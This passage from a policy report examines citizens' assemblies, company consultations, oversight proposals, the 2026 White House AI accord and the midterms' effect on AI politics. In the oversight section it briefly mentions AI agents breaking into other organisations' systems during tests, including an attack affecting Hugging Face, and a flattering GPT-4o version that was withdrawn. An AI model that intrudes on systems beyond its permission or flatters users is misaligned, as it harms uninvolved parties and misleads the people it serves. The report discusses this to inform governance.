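|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Connected by Data, a British campaign group | 11 people | Public events around the UK's AI safety summit |
| Citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | Belgian government | 60 people | The role of AI in the EU |
| Online deliberation, 2024 | Taiwanese government | About 440 people | Deepfakes and fraudulent advertising |
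| Panel on Democratic Resilience, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 people | Democracy, with AI as one topic among many |

The British panel spent a week listening to companies, researchers and campaigners. Its seven recommendations included a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members. The government had not commissioned the panel, so ministers had no duty to reply. The panel's eleven members were too few to represent the country statistically, but they can show which arguments persuade people new to the subject.

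Belgium held its panel over three weekends between February and April 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers, and presented the members' report to politicians. By then negotiators had already agreed on the main provisions of the EU's AI Act, so the report came too late to influence them.

Taiwan's exercise had a clearer effect. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and some of the people who replied deliberated online. Audrey Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, describes 44 virtual tables of ten people. An AI system showed transcripts, summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet people to speak. Only ideas that everyone at a table could live with went forward, which filtered out the most drastic proposals. Four months later Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law requiring online platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements. As the responsible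 minister, Tang has an interest in the method's success, and the government might have acted anyway because fraudulent advertisements were already unpopular.

The European panel finished on 22 November 2026 with 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times lists AI among about ten subjects that members discussed, alongside social media, inequality and crisis preparation. On technology, the members wanted people to benefit from new opportunities while the risks are properly managed, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*. That aim is uncontroversial and gives little guidance on how to treat a frontier developer. Canada's assemblies on democratic expression were more specific and asked for transparency when algorithms make decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches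 to Inclusive Governance*.

American panels that have dealt only with AI include a civic assembly in Snohomish, Washington, and a set of panels in Utah (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*).

### Exercises run by the companies

Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive effect. Most also accepted that a chatbot could seem human, or use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew. Meta held another forum on generative AI in 2024. It was free to ignore the results of these forums. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, writes that it has since grown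 into an effort across several companies.

Anthropic tried a different method in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on each other's, but did not discuss them. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) classes this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, as a way of collecting preferences. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of the ideas matched those in the constitution its own staff had written. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* points out that the model trained on the public's version was less biased than the standard one in some areas.

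Anthropic then went back to writing the principles itself. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, objects that none of the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had a say. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. Because it interviewed only Claude users, people who avoid AI or use only a competitor's product had no chance to take part.

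OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to the scale that the company's reach could support.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

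In the survey, people twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one range.

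The 15 people who had heard only a little about such arguments before changed their minds most. Nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among ten self-described experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one, but these numbers are too small to reveal a pattern. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

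The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already far more worried than most people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result. The study shows that about an hour of argument can change the views of people who are new to a subject, but an assembly with speakers on several sides might have changed their views differently.

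The deficit model predicts that people worry less as they learn more. The newcomers at Harvard became more worried, while most participants in Meta's forum came away with a favourable view of AI. The two audiences were different, and the first heard about extinction while the second heard about chatbots. How worried people end up probably depends on what they hear as well as how much they learn.

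### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to help decide how fast frontier AI develops. They make their case in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared on 23 September, eleven days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress. Their argument has five steps:

1. Companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because Washington and Beijing are also racing, and each fears that restraint would help the other. American companies and officials then cite China as a reason to avoid binding rules.
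2. Both races resemble a "stag hunt", in which everyone would prefer to cooperate if they could trust the others to do the same.
3. To build that trust, the players need a way to verify what the others are doing, and a witness whom all of them believe.
4. Evaluators chosen by the companies, who judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.
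5. A citizens' assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of companies and governments could slow the race where slogans cannot.

The name in the second step comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. Suppose that a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each of two developers, that racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and that slowing down alone is worth 0. A developer who thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect 4p from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down if p is above one half. A trusted witness could raise p above that threshold.

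The result changes if the prize for winning the race is much bigger. If racing while the rival waits is worth 5, and racing is still worth 2 when the rival races too, a developer can expect 2 + 3p from racing. That is more than the 4p it can expect from waiting, for every value of p, so it would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it. President Trump seems to see the race this way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, as quoted by Hendrix. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth little if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their second step therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is, and governments disagree about this.

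The fourth step is convincing, since a company that sets its own thresholds can pass its own test. The fifth is harder to accept. Assembly members could not inspect a model themselves, so rivals would still need a reason to trust the technical evaluators they relied on. The assembly would also have to be credible to both the American and Chinese governments. Organisers could hardly recruit Chinese members at random without their government's permission, and American officials might then doubt that those members spoke freely. An international inspectorate, like the one that checks nuclear materials, could also verify a slowdown. An assembly would be better suited to deciding what risks the inspectors should look for and how much risk is acceptable.

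In an essay the month before, Landemore had proposed a faster start. In the first stage, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft global constitution within months. In the second, participants would discuss the draft with each other online. National assemblies, with referendums where possible, would then lead to a global assembly that could change or replace the text. This plan relies on the companies to collect and summarise the public's answers, whereas the September proposal requires independence from them. Landemore argues that no other format would be fast enough, but admits that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy.

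The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become a regular part of international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI. In September it was preparing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly already exists. It launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race*.

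### Who chooses the experts

Critics worry that organisers can steer an assembly by choosing what its members hear. The shift among newcomers at Harvard suggests that this can happen. Organisers can reduce the risk by inviting speakers who disagree, publishing all the evidence and letting members call their own witnesses. To test for steering, they could give two randomly selected groups different lists of speakers. If both groups reached similar conclusions, the choice of speakers probably mattered little.

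These safeguards work less well for frontier AI because many of the best-informed people work for the developers, and members cannot ask about an unreleased model they have not been told about. AI facilitators could add another bias. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. A model that summarised the world's opinions could leave some out without anyone intending it.

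### Recommendations that bind nobody

Most assemblies can only advise. In France, 150 citizens spent nine months on climate policy and made 149 proposals in June 2020. President Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of the proposals. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

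An assembly has more influence if the authority decides in advance how it will use the result. In 2017, 64% of an Irish assembly's members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. The government held a referendum the following year, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. FRFG's *Reflections from the European Citizens' Panel on Intergenerational Fairness* says that the European Commission had committed itself to using the panel's work, and *Treating all generations fairly* (2026) reports that the Commission developed a strategy based on the panel's recommendations.

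*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to give a panel's decisions about AI some force without placing a new duty on developers. A council of 100 Americans chosen by lot would receive three months of training and then select three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. Only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts. Companies could refuse, but they would lose an important customer. The council would have no say over models that a company never sells to the government, including those deployed only internally.

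### Is an assembly too slow?

The European panel took 65 days from its first session to its last. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 45% in that time. Over the nine months of the French climate convention it would grow almost fivefold, and recruitment adds months. An assembly that tried to judge a particular model could easily finish after that model's replacement had come out.

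In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes giving assemblies questions about values and acceptable risk, which do not require members to diagnose a technical emergency. Xiyue suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in a crisis and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. For example, members could decide what evidence should be enough to halt a training run, and officials could apply that decision within hours. This is a good approach to dangers that people can describe beforehand, but officials would still have to use their own judgement if an incident took a form nobody had expected.

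### Decisions by people nobody elected

Voters can remove a legislator but not a member of a citizens' assembly. In Stefanotti's *47 citizens assemblies*, DemNext founder Claudia Chwalisz argues that this is an advantage, because people who can't be re-elected have no campaigns to finance and can think beyond the next election. But it also means that members aren't accountable to voters, and lobbyists who knew their identities could still approach them.

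Ireland's experience suggests that voters should make the final decision on major changes. The abortion referendum confirmed what the assembly had recommended. In March 2024, however, voters decisively rejected two constitutional amendments based on the recommendations of a later assembly on gender equality. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so the result may reflect the government's choices more than the members' judgment, but an assembly's approval did not guarantee public support.

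In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Henry Farrell questions more broadly why people who want democratic control of AI have focused so heavily on deliberation and selection by lot. He and the political scientist Hahrie Han prefer a view of politics based on "contentious publics", groups that form around conflicts and fight for their interests. A union that threatens to strike may win more from a company than a balanced panel could. Assemblies can hear from such groups but have no comparable way to put pressure on anyone.

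### Questions the companies choose

DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* criticises company-run exercises because the companies set the agenda, the results are only advisory, and some exclude people who know nothing about AI. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* compares OpenAI's programme to market research and says it had no connection to the company's release decisions. None of the exercises described here asked the public whether a company should train or release its next model.

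In the companies' defence, some of their questions are important. Whether a chatbot may behave like a human matters to people who grow attached to one, and a company can act on the answer quickly. No government had asked 81,000 people about AI in a single week, either. The companies could deal with much of the criticism by paying for an assembly but letting somebody else choose the question, and by promising in advance to explain publicly why they rejected any recommendation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "democracy levels" that outsiders could use to judge how much power a company has handed over. An exercise about a chatbot's tone that leaves every decision to the company would score low, however many people took part.

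## Democratic oversight: the case for it, the objections, and whether public opinion has any effect

Democratic oversight requires that citizens or their representatives have the power to know what a developer is doing (including things it would rather keep quiet), to question the people responsible and get an answer, and to change what the company does, for example by delaying a launch or stopping a training run. The Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed in 2025 were consulted but did not have oversight, because none of them could make the company do anything differently.

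### Two imaginary companies

A company can be transparent without being subject to oversight. Suppose a company publishes everything, from its training methods and accident logs to its board minutes, but ignores letters from legislators and sends nobody to hearings, and no law restrains it. Outsiders would know a great deal about the company and could embarrass it, but they couldn't make it explain or change anything. Its owners could also stop publishing at any time.

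Another company, Vault, publishes nothing, but an elected committee can read all its files, question any employee and veto any model. Vault is much closer to democratic oversight than Glass, but voters can't tell whether the committee is doing its job. The US Congress has had this problem with the intelligence agencies. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false but could not say so, and the public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks. Vault's committee could reduce the problem by publishing its members' votes, the number of vetoes and its reasons in general terms.

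### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system. The companies also promise to keep their models from hacking into other people's systems.

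The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it morally binding. It gives the public none of the three powers. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies do not promise to publish the findings or send them to Congress. No elected body gains a right to question anyone. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the company decides what to do about it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set their own standards.

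The accord could still make models safer, because a good auditor may find faults that the company missed. It also lets critics hold the companies to a public promise. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023, and three years later Congress had not turned them into law.

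On 4 October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have until about the start of February 2027 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several of the companies. Voters will learn something from the report if Trump publishes it, but his administration has not always been open about its plans for AI. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models, which annoyed smaller developers.

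### The argument for oversight

The case for democratic oversight of frontier AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier development puts people at risk who have no part in it, and possibly everyone.
2. People whom a decision puts at risk are owed a say in it.
3. Markets, company boards and executives' own judgement do not give them one.
4. Elected bodies or bodies of citizens should therefore oversee frontier development.

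Political theorists call the idea behind the second premise the all-affected principle. Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Applying the principle to companies requires a further reason, which is that a few developers can now expose the public to risks on a scale that used to require a government.

### Who is at risk, and who is owed a say

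Sceptics object that the worst dangers are speculative, and that a democracy should not restrict research because of disasters that may never happen. But the first premise doesn't depend on disaster, because the organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered had not agreed to take part in its tests. Sceptics can reply that such break-ins justify fines and compensation, not a veto over research. That is a reasonable argument against the power to change, since a government needs strong evidence of danger before it halts a training run, but it needs much less evidence to ask what happened.

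The philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the all-affected principle itself in 1974. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will greatly affect all four, yet nobody thinks they should have a vote on it. Nozick's example shows that being affected by a decision is not enough to justify a say in it. But the woman is deciding about her own life, unlike a developer whose agent enters someone else's computer. His objection does not defeat the narrower principle that people are owed a say when somebody else's decision exposes them to serious harm they cannot avoid.

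Even the narrower principle raises a problem about foreigners. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, the all-affected principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Congress represents about 4% of humanity, and Australians have no vote in the country where OpenAI is based. Even if Congress oversaw the company perfectly on behalf of American voters, it might tolerate risks that fell mainly on people abroad. Other countries can partly protect themselves by setting conditions for access to their markets, as Australia plans to, or by negotiating treaties. Company executives are not elected at all, so the exclusion of foreign voters is a poor reason to leave the decision to them.

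### Consent, boards and executives

Defenders of the market argue that the public already has a say because people choose which products to use. On this view, hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users have accepted OpenAI's terms, and any who dislike how it behaves can leave. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o showed that customers do have some influence.

But customers can accept a risk only for themselves. Many people don't use chatbots, and other people's ChatGPT subscriptions didn't mean that Hugging Face had consented to an attack. Customers also can't object to an internal model they have never heard of. And a market gives the most influence to whoever spends the most, unlike an election, in which each citizen has one vote.

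Company boards can restrain executives, but the public does not choose their members. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then had a formal duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after staff threatened to leave and investors protested. Nvidia's board came under political pressure in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during an espionage scandal, and that the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It reversed itself within a week, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so.

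An elected politician changed a decision at Nvidia, but this was not democratic oversight, because Trump and Vance acted without a hearing or published evidence, and no law gave them authority over the appointment. The case concerned a job rather than the safety of a model, so it is limited evidence about the accord, which Nvidia also signed. But it suggests that an independent board committee may struggle to resist a powerful person who wants a particular answer.

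### Can elected bodies do it well?

Some critics accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because they think voters would do the job badly. The low scores on Lundgren and Tallberg's quiz lend some support to this view. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to have incompetent decisions imposed on them, and that better-informed citizens should perhaps have more power.

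A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows how much a majority's accuracy depends on the competence of individual voters. If 101 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, so when a misunderstanding is common, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single voter. People who read the same news also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of having many voters even when most of them are fairly well informed.

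But voters don't have to decide whether a particular model can hack into a bank. They elect representatives, who can hire people to find out. Engineers have no special authority on how much risk to accept in exchange for new medicines or cheaper software. The two questions are hard to separate, though, because someone who misjudges the size of a risk will also misjudge whether it is worth taking. Citizens' assemblies are one attempt to deal with this problem.

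A more practical objection is that legislatures are too slow to review each model, but they normally set rules and let officials apply them. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July, would originally have let the secretary of commerce suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. The secretary could sign such an order within hours. However, voters would then depend on one member of the president's cabinet, who might share the president's enthusiasm for the industry.

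The most serious argument against strict limits is the rivalry with China. If American rules let Chinese developers take the lead, Americans would face systems over which they had no influence. That risk justifies caution about long pauses that only one country observes, but it does little to justify keeping a breach secret.

Giving legislators sensitive information also creates more opportunities for leaks and theft. Congress has handled this risk in intelligence oversight since the 1970s by restricting the most secret material to small committees. Overseers of AI would mostly need incident logs, test results and records of who approved what, and only rarely model weights or training methods.

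### Do governments follow public opinion?

Even well-designed oversight achieves little if representatives ignore their constituents. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known evidence that American politicians do this. They took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared three possible influences: the views of people with middle incomes, the views of people at the 90th income percentile, and the positions of major interest groups.

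The government adopted policy changes about 18% of the time when about one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The views of middle-income people had almost no effect after accounting for those of affluent people and interest groups.

Other political scientists found this less alarming. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in 2017 and found that middle-income and affluent people were on the same side of about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Gilens and Page's defenders answer that ordinary people don't have power if they win only when richer people happen to agree with them. The data can't easily settle this, because it is hard to separate the influence of two groups that usually want the same thing.

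For AI, how much attention an issue gets may matter more. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared public opinion and law on 39 policies in the American states and found that the law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. The match was better on issues people had heard more about.

Colorado shows how public opinion on AI can fail to become law. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024. In May 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the act, the governor signed a weaker replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC's complaint that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". National polls at the time showed that the public favoured more regulation.

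In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to have safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but his stand on AI didn't stop him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back.

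### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which rival groups spent heavily to influence AI policy. They did so mainly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election but may not give money directly to candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
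| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that shows $79 million of spending on House and Senate seats. The groups' totals are higher partly because they also spent elsewhere, such as on the race for governor of Florida. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the nonprofit did not use the money for elections.

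Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records in late October and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The groups had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single Democratic contest in New York.

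That contest centred on Alex Bores, who helped write New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future wanted to scare politicians away from AI safety, it got little for its money. The contest also angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

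In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom her Democratic opponent called "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

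These results don't show how voters respond to an argument about AI, because both networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). The networks also weren't the biggest spenders in the election. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, spent more than $445 million, mostly to help Republicans.

### What voters told the exit polls

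In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. According to the subtitle of Time magazine's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centres "helped fuel Democratic victories" while well-funded groups on the industry's side struggled to win races.

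The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of technology, interprets the same election differently. It points to an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. Gallup ranked the subject tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. In several of the NBC exit polls, it came last among the issues listed.

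These figures are consistent with each other, because a voter may call six issues major and still decide on the price of food. Nearly nine in ten voters described the cost of living as a crucial or major factor, according to Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026), so AI's 56% is far from the top. Cato has the better evidence on how AI ranked. Time's claim is compatible with that evidence, because an issue that matters a little to many people can still decide a close race. Cato accepts that AI probably influenced many voters in some important contests, and it found that 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI a crucial or major factor.

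### Separating AI from the general swing

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Voters were angry about prices and unhappy with Trump, so many Democrats who criticised AI companies would have won anyway. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) lists several who campaigned against data centres and won, and *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) counts at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a national moratorium. Without knowing how many supporters of a moratorium lost, we can't tell whether supporting one helped.

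A survey of 1,000 Americans in August offers somewhat better evidence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents still leaned towards the Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and other traits. But the survey can't show which view came first, and some people may have turned against data centres because Democratic politicians they already liked were attacking them.

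The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* looks at a single district in southern New Jersey. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican who had supported a large data centre there, won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by 3 in 2026. Residents had campaigned against the project for months, and some put up "Republicans for Mullock" signs in support of his opponent. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in South Carolina and Kansas that had looked safe for decades, so part of the 20-point swing may reflect a wider shift against the party. Researchers could compare precincts close to a planned data centre with similar precincts farther away in the same district. If the nearer ones moved more towards the Democrats, the data centre would be a likely cause.

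The campaign did change how politicians behaved. In December 2025, *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* (Heer, 2025) accused the party's leaders of following donors instead of voters on AI. Less than a year later, dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry, and the day after the election the Republican senator Josh Hawley backed a national moratorium on data centres. Politicians respond to what they think voters want, so a belief that AI lost Republicans votes could affect policy even if researchers later find the effect was small.

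### Do votes against data centres control frontier models?

Voters in ten states also decided directly on local restrictions. They approved 40 of 41 measures by Stan's count and 44 of 47 by Slade and colleagues' count. About half of the successful ones were in Ohio. Some banned data centres outright, and others only required approval or changed zoning rules. One of the measures, in Kansas, was about a type of battery storage. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on the measures, with a clear majority of 77% in favour. This was a small group of voters compared with the roughly 112 million Americans who voted in the previous midterms, over 400 times as many.

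These voters had real power, but their decision was about a building. In the August survey, the most common reason respondents gave in their own words for opposing data centres was environmental harm, at 28%, followed by damage to the quality of life, at 15%. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers. Residents who stop a data centre also gain no right to know what models it would have trained or to question the company that would have trained them. That company can be far removed from the building itself. In New Jersey, a local firm is building the centre with a concrete manufacturer, the provider Nebius will run it, and Microsoft will use the computing power.

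A developer can also go elsewhere. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* reports Politico's view that the midterm results are unlikely to stop the spread of data centres but could make them more expensive, and that companies might move to states with fewer restrictions. Cato mentions a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia. If enough places refused data centres, developers would have less computing power and would have to train fewer or smaller models. That would slow safety research as well as risky training, because a shortage of electricity would affect both.

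### What has followed by December 2026

The quickest response in Congress also concerned data centres. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election, though the election may have helped it advance. Proposals to give the public or its representatives power over frontier models had made less progress.

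| Proposal | Power it would give | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Officials learn of incidents and could suspend a dangerous model | Under revision, no new text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development pauses until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Its sponsor plans to press for it |
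| House select committee on AI | Members could question developers | Undecided |

Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. This would cover the internal research the public hears least about. She may have to proceed without her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It intends to assess AI incidents as they happen, but as an informal group it cannot compel companies to answer.

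Congress will find it hard to change the law in the next two years. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Leading the Future's spokesman told reporters after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each house, which would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A group therefore needs far fewer allies in Congress to block regulation than to pass it.

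Once Democrats control the committees in January, they will need no Republican votes to use the other two powers, and the president cannot veto a subpoena. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have signalled plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against a select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

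The states may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and picked up five attorney general offices, including those in Texas and Ohio. California created a process for validating AI auditors in October, before the election. But states enacted only 131 of the 1,134 AI bills they considered in 2025, according to a technology trade group cited by Broadband Breakfast, and most AI legislation has little to do with how companies develop frontier models.
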